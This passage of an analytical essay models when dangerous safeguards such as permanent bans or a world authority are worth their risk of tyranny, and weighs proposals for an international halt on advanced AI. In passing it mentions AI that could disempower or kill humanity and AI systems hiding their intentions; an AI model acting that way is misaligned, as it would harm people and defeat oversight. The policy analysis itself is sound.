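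We can compare these designs using the earlier calculation. Assume again that people have a 1% chance per century of adopting a harmful ban and a 20% chance of restoring a needed ban that is missing. With ordinary repeal, they have a 20% chance per century of removing a harmful ban and a 1% chance of dropping a needed one. Suppose a supermajority requirement and a delay cut these chances to 10% and 0.1%. Suppose also that when bans expire every century, people fail to renew half of the harmful ones and, through neglect, 5% of the needed ones.

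| Design | Share of time a harmful ban is in force | Share of time a needed ban is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One-way ratchet | approaches 100% | 0% |
| Loosening by supermajority after a delay | 9% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary repeal | 5% | 5% |
| Expiry unless renewed | 2% | 20% |

With these invented numbers, expiry is safest if a harmful ban is more than about five times as dangerous as a missing one. Ordinary repeal is safest between that point and the point where the two are about equally dangerous. If a missing ban is more dangerous than a harmful one, the supermajority with a delay is safest up to a ratio of about 180, and the ratchet is safest above that. If only the first 100 centuries matter, the ratchet becomes safer than the supermajority at a ratio of about 60. Different assumptions would move these points, but the ratchet would still have to be safer than a rule that people can loosen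 slowly, which is much harder than being safer than one they can repeal quickly.

The milder designs have weaknesses too. If a new disease arrives and the research needed for a vaccine is illegal, a ten-year delay could be as deadly as a permanent ban. An emergency exception would help, but a captor could declare an emergency to use it. If bans expire, every generation must vote to renew them, and a small group that can block the vote can end a needed ban without having to defend ending it.

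People could also combine the designs by letting a ban become permanent only after several generations had renewed it. If each generation had a 10% chance of failing to notice a harmful ban, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that three in a row would miss it would be one in 1,000. But each generation would learn about the ban from the one before, so the real chance would be higher.

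### Which prohibitions suit a ratchet?

A permanent ban is least risky when it covers a narrowly defined act that people can hardly imagine needing. Releasing a disease designed to kill most of humanity is a good candidate, but studying one is not, because someone might have to do that to develop a vaccine. The same material or machine can have both terrible and essential uses, and the founders can't know what people will need in 5,000 years. For example, they might ban nuclear explosions in space without knowing about a comet that only a nuclear explosion could stop.

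The bans that are safest to make permanent also do the least to stop a determined attacker. Someone willing to kill most of humanity won't obey a law against it. Surveillance systems such as Bostrom's are meant to stop people while they are still preparing, which means restricting knowledge, equipment and materials. Those restrictions are the most likely to turn out to be mistakes, so people need to be able to remove them.

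A ratchet may work better when it restricts the keepers of a safeguard than when it restricts everyone else. Founders could let later generations reduce the keepers' powers but never enlarge them. An agency that inspects laboratories could then never gain the right to arrest journalists, even in a crisis. If one generation cut the agency's powers too far, it would stop protecting people, but they could found a new agency as long as the ratchet applied only to the old one. The keepers would still look for ways to read their existing powers more broadly, so someone else would have to interpret the limits.

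## When is a safeguard's own danger worth accepting?

The earlier calculations counted every final failure of a safeguard as equal to extinction. But capture leaves people alive, and they may disagree about whether life under a permanent tyranny would be better or worse than no life. Anyone choosing between a threat and a dangerous safeguard needs to know how much the choice depends on that disagreement.

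### A break-even rule

Count each century of free civilisation as one unit of value. Keep the constant rates from the earlier model: *u* for the threat without a safeguard, *r* for the threat with one, and *c* for the safeguard's own danger, which for simplicity is now always capture. Without the safeguard, civilisation lasts 1/*u* centuries on average, so its future is worth 1/*u*. With the safeguard, people stay free for 1/(*r* + *c*) centuries on average, and there is a *c*/(*r* + *c*) chance that this period ends in capture instead of extinction. If everything that happens after capture is worth *V*, the protected future is worth

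(1 + *cV*)/(*r* + *c*)

Let *L* be the loss from capture as a share of the value of the unprotected future, so that *V* = (1 − *L*)/*u*. Extinction leaves nothing, so a capture exactly as bad as extinction has *L* = 1. If capture destroyed half of the value, *L* would be 0.5, and if it made life worse than nothing, *L* would be above 1. The safeguard is worth having if the protected future is worth more than 1/*u*, which simplifies to

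*L* < (*u* − *r*)/*c*

This divides the extinction risk that the safeguard removes each century by the capture risk that it adds.

In the earlier example, the threat is 1%, the remaining threat is 0.1% and the capture risk is 0.3%. The limit is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so capture would have to be three times as bad as extinction to rule the safeguard out. Without the safeguard, people can expect 100 free centuries. With it, they can expect 250, followed by a three-in-four chance of capture. The two futures are equally good only if capture is as bad as 200 free centuries are good, since 250 − (0.75 × 200) = 100.

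If the threat is only 0.1% and the safeguard cuts it to 0.01%, with the same capture risk of 0.3%, the limit falls to 0.3. The safeguard is then not worth having if capture would destroy 30% or more of the future's value. The table shows how dangerous a safeguard can be before it does more harm than good.

| Loss from capture (*L*) | Highest acceptable capture risk per century, threat cut from 1% to 0.1% | Same, threat cut from 0.1% to 0.01% |
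|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1 (as bad as extinction) | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.009% |

Two people who agree about every hazard rate can therefore still disagree about the safeguard. But a tenfold change in the threat affects the decision as much as a tenfold change in how bad capture is, so other people may argue about values when they actually disagree about the threat.

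The rule leaves out the safeguard's everyday burdens. If the safeguard reduces the value of every free century by a fraction *k*, the limit becomes (*u*(1 − *k*) − *r*)/*c*. For example, if wearing one of Bostrom's surveillance tags made life 10% worse, the limit in the first example would fall from 3 to about 2.7.

### How bad would capture be?

A captured world might keep most of its value if its rulers cared only about staying in power, since people could still raise children, cure diseases and enjoy their lives. People might also become free again. MacAskill notes in the Forethought essay on lasting institutions that a world dictator could later give up power or think carefully about what to value. If there were a 50% chance that people regained everything they had lost, and capture were otherwise as bad as extinction, *L* would be 0.5.

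MacAskill is not optimistic about this. He thinks that people who seize power over the world are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and so more likely to do something extremely bad, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment. They would also never have to defend their views against critics. And the chance of recovery may shrink with time. Rulers who can secure their power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty.

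However, such a world might not need terror. MacAskill suggests that rulers with advanced technology could design their subjects to approve of them, which would make surveillance unnecessary. People might suffer much less than they did under Stalin, but nobody would want to escape.

How long the captured world lasts can matter more than how unpleasant it is. Suppose the captors keep the threat at 0.1% per century and nobody ever overthrows them. Their world would then last 1,000 centuries on average, ten times as long as a free civilisation would last without the safeguard.

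| Value of a century under the captors, compared with a free one | Value of the captured world, in free centuries | Loss from capture (*L*) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good | 500 | −4 (a gain) |
| A tenth as good | 100 | 0 |
| Worth nothing | 0 | 1 |
| As bad as a fifth of a free century is good | −200 | 3 |

The first row implies that people without a safeguard should welcome a tyranny if it lasts long enough and life under it is half as good. Many would reject this and conclude that freedom can't be traded for extra centuries in this way. In the last row, moderate misery is enough to reach the limit of 3 if it lasts 100,000 years.

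Some supporters of strong safeguards consider extinction the greater loss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt the development of AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), list mass surveillance and extreme concentrations of power among the dangers of AI, but think humanity could probably survive these. They consider AI that permanently disempowers humanity, and plausibly kills everyone, a greater and less reversible danger. This is a good reason to put *L* below 1 if tyrannies eventually end, but it doesn't apply to a tyranny that AI systems could keep in place forever.

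80,000 Hours takes a darker view of permanent totalitarianism. It describes millions or billions of people trapped with very little hope of recovery as "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction". People with suffering-focused views, which prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, have a particular reason to agree, because extinction at least ends suffering. They might set *L* at 10 or higher, and would then reject the safeguard in the first example. Someone who thinks extinction would be no loss can't use the rule, because they see no benefit in preventing extinction to weigh against the danger of capture.

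### If another civilisation took humanity's place

Under the rule, a safeguard is worth accepting only if the loss from capture, divided by the loss from extinction, is less than (*u* − *r*)/*c*. So far we have assumed that extinction means losing everything, but MacAskill argues that the universe might lose much less.

If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. It would have hundreds of millions of years to do so before the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together these guesses imply roughly a one in four chance that no one would replace humanity. If a replacement would be just as valuable on average, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it first seems.

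The limit on capture falls by the same proportion. The safeguard is now worth having only if capture would destroy less than 75% of the future's value in the first example, down from 300%, and less than 7.5% in the second, down from 30%. The loss from capture isn't discounted this way, because captors who ruled the Earth would leave no room for another species to replace them. If they also spread through space, they might keep aliens out.

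Both probabilities are guesses about events nobody has observed. The argument also assumes that replacements would be about as good as humans, and MacAskill expects most readers to think they would be worse. The argument works poorly for disasters that also kill most other animals. And it counts only the value of the distant future, so it would matter little to someone who mainly wants to prevent billions of deaths.

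The argument applies differently to AI because, as MacAskill points out, AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build their own civilisation. The long-term loss then depends on whether that civilisation would be worse than a human one.

### Protecting the future from competition

A strong world authority might also prevent a loss other than extinction or tyranny. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a past example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farmland could feed more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over land. In the future, digital minds competing for work might lose every trait that didn't make them more productive, possibly including consciousness.

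If the result fell drastically short of what humanity could have achieved, it would count as an existential catastrophe, which Assadi calls value erosion. It would then be part of the threat *u*, so it would be worth accepting more danger from a world government that prevented it. But Assadi warns that moving towards a world government raises the risk of a global tyranny, and suggests that cooperation between separate governments may be more promising. Technology that made defence much easier than attack could also work, because people could then safely ignore their competitors.

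Assadi also doubts that people could do much about value erosion. The benefit of trying is the risk if nobody acts minus the risk if people make their best reasonable effort, much like *u* − *r*. Value erosion is most likely if competition shapes history more than leaders' decisions do, and in that case deliberate efforts to stop it might change little. If so, the founders would have accepted a real danger of tyranny for a very small benefit.

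### Would a ban on advanced AI need a world authority?

People who disagree about an indefinite ban on advanced AI disagree about nearly all of these quantities. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of something like such a ban, by which he meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He argued that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government, and plausibly a global police state.

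His first reason is that every country would be tempted to cheat. Governments have repeatedly failed to get rid of tax havens, although nearly all of them lose revenue to the few countries that profit. A country that developed advanced AI while the others held back might gain far more than a tax haven does, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

He also expects the technology to become too cheap to control. At first, governments could monitor a few companies with enormous data centres. But the price of computing power has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban on making computer hardware raised its cost by 1,000%, falling prices might cancel that increase in about a decade. One study of image-recognition programs found that better algorithms halved the computing power they needed about every nine months. At that rate, better algorithms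 alone would cancel the same cost increase in under three years. To stop algorithms from improving, governments would have to control what researchers write and share, which most people regard as free speech.

Matthew Barnett accepts that a police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. He thought the evidence in 2023 was far too weak to show that one was, partly because the AI system GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Another 2023 essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, also argued that enforcing a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

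Supporters of a ban reply that it would hardly add to the power governments already have. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls restricting one research programme "a drop in the bucket". Governments have banned chemical weapons and signed treaties on nuclear arms without becoming totalitarian. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, says the ban would need real monitoring and strict enforcement. *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence*, in the magazine Persuasion, argues that both are possible because advanced AI depends on a large industrial process that governments can trace.

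These comparisons hold as long as dangerous AI needs rare and expensive equipment. Inspectors could then watch specialised chips the way they watch plutonium, and would have little reason to watch people. Matthew Barnett's argument is about what happens when chips no longer limit who can build dangerous AI.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty partly confirms his worry. It would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. But Matthew Barnett thinks roughly 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train an AI system as capable as a human. The limits on training and chips would therefore have to fall as algorithms improved.

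For this reason, the treaty also restricts research. According to MIRI's May 2026 summary, the restrictions would cover research on ways of training general-purpose AI that greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing power it needs. Governments would create or empower agencies to enforce them, while research on uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. The restrictions are much narrower than the surveillance of everyone that Bostrom describes, but they still mean monitoring what some people study and publish.

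Commenting on Matthew Barnett's essay, one reader argued that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely because people and governments would almost certainly abandon an AI pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's people already lived in closed autocracies and that totalitarian states had been very powerful in the last century. If the reader is right, an indefinite ban would tend to lapse before it led to tyranny, but people would then lose its protection when AI had become cheap enough to be most dangerous.

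Another reply is that AI could lead to tyranny even without a ban. The rule counts only the capture risk that a safeguard adds. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but believe the risk is smaller than on the current course, on which governments or companies could use advanced AI for surveillance and propaganda. If they are right, *c* is negative and the ban involves no trade-off between extinction and tyranny.

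In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a halt with other courses (Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, did not write the 2023 essay). They rate the risk of a harmful lock-in, such as a stable world dictatorship, as medium under a halt, high if the United States races to dominate AI, and medium if governments leave AI companies mostly alone. Their ratings therefore don't show that a halt would make tyranny less likely than leaving the companies mostly alone. They warn that central control of computing power is a major risk of its own, and list how to avoid authoritarianism as an open research question.

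*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint in principle, arguing that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably hold back AI development considerably. It leaves open which forms of restraint would be feasible and desirable in practice, a question it finds hardest to answer for restraint between countries. But it doesn't dismiss an extraordinary international effort, because political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

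### How would a ban end?

Supporters of these proposals want to postpone advanced AI rather than ban it forever. Scher and colleagues would wait until people can develop it safely, "potentially decades". Peter Barnett and Scher say a halt should last as long as needed, whether years, decades or centuries, and end when there is "justified confidence" that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. In the meantime, the list of permitted systems would grow as people understood them better, and an international project might carefully develop more advanced ones.

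Matthew Barnett thinks the conditions for ending a ban might never be met. If companies have to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions, he doubts they could do so within decades, or perhaps centuries. A long ban would also leave researchers with much more computing power than they had been allowed to use, so AI might improve suddenly once the ban was lifted. People who foresaw this might keep extending the ban. In 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

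An earlier treaty proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have required its members to hold a review conference at least once a year. MIRI's summary describes a conference every three years. A technical body could adjust the limits on training, and in an emergency its director could change them alone for up to thirty days. Any fundamental change would need the unanimous agreement of an Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China.

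The treaty therefore has regular reviews but no expiry date, and either country could keep it in force after the danger had passed. If each council member has an 80% chance of agreeing to end the ban when it is safe, and members decide independently, two will both agree 64% of the time, but five will all agree only 33% of the time. Scher and colleagues want few members partly because this makes the treaty easier to change. But a small council also means fewer governments need to cooperate to misuse it.

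A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it wouldn't escape the ban. During that time, the council and the technical body could make sure it didn't keep the means to develop superintelligence. The treaty would also let members impose sanctions on anyone trying to develop it and, as a last resort, carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities.

These provisions make sense if one country's mistake could kill everyone, because a ban that any country could ignore after a year would offer little protection. But they also make the right to withdraw a weak protection against a captured council. Peter Barnett and Scher face the same problem when they ask how to make a halt withstand short-term political changes, since whatever stops a reckless government from ending the halt may also stop a sensible one.

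Governments could also prepare to stop AI development without stopping it yet, just as they could look for dangerous asteroids before building anything to move them. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) recommends steps that would keep this option open at a relatively small cost today. The Existential Risk Observatory has proposed a treaty, described in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, that is conditional on the risks having become unacceptable. Preparing reduces the time people spend under a powerful authority. But somebody would still have to decide when the danger was great enough, and a system for tracking every advanced chip could be misused even before a ban began.

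### Why a passing threat calls for a temporary safeguard

The break-even rule assumed constant rates, but people can also apply it one century at a time. A safeguard is worth keeping for another century if the extinction risk it removes, multiplied by the loss from extinction, is larger than the capture risk it adds, multiplied by the loss from capture.

The first and second examples could describe the same safeguard at different times. While the threat is 1%, the safeguard is worth keeping unless capture would be at least three times as bad as extinction. Once the threat falls to 0.1%, it is worth keeping only if capture would destroy less than 30% of the future's value.

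Advanced AI might be a passing threat of this kind if most of the danger comes from building it before anyone knows how to control it. Suppose that building it now carries a 10% chance of extinction, a figure Scher and colleagues say many experts accept, and that a halt would give researchers time to reduce this to 2%. Suppose also that the halt needs a world government, as Matthew Barnett argues, and that the risk of lasting tyranny is the one implied by Caplan's estimate of 25% over a thousand years. The table shows how long the halt could last before the danger of tyranny outweighed the benefit, both in this case and if the halt reduced the chance of extinction from only 1% to 0.2%.

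| How bad lasting tyranny would be | Longest halt worth having, extinction risk cut from 10% to 2% | Same, extinction risk cut from 1% to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as extinction | 630 years | 56 years |
| As bad as extinction | 300 years | 28 years |
| Three times as bad | 95 years | 9 years |

On these assumptions, someone who takes the 10% figure seriously should accept a fifty-year halt even if tyranny would be three times as bad as extinction. Someone who believes the 1% figure should accept it only if tyranny would be considerably less bad than extinction. The halt also has to last long enough for the research to succeed. If that took 200 years, a halt would be too dangerous for anyone who thought tyranny three times as bad as extinction. But if the treaty's institutions were only a tenth as dangerous as a world government, the longest acceptable halt would be about ten times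 as long in each case.

Delaying advanced AI would also postpone its benefits. Matthew Barnett expects it to make people far richer and to speed up cures for ageing and disease, so a delay might mean that many people alive today die before these advances arrive. A permanent halt would give up the benefits altogether. He also worries that after centuries under a ban, people might come to see stagnation as natural and never lift the ban, although he doesn't think this particularly likely.

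The danger might not pass when researchers learn to build safe AI, because, as another reader of his essay pointed out, people could probably still build unsafe systems. Peter Barnett and Scher ask whether a large number of safe AI systems could prevent the harm from a few dangerous ones, but leave the question open. If safe systems could do this, the ban could end once they were in place. Otherwise, people would need some restrictions for as long as anyone could build dangerous AI, and would have to accept the risks of a permanent safeguard even if its founders had meant it to be temporary.
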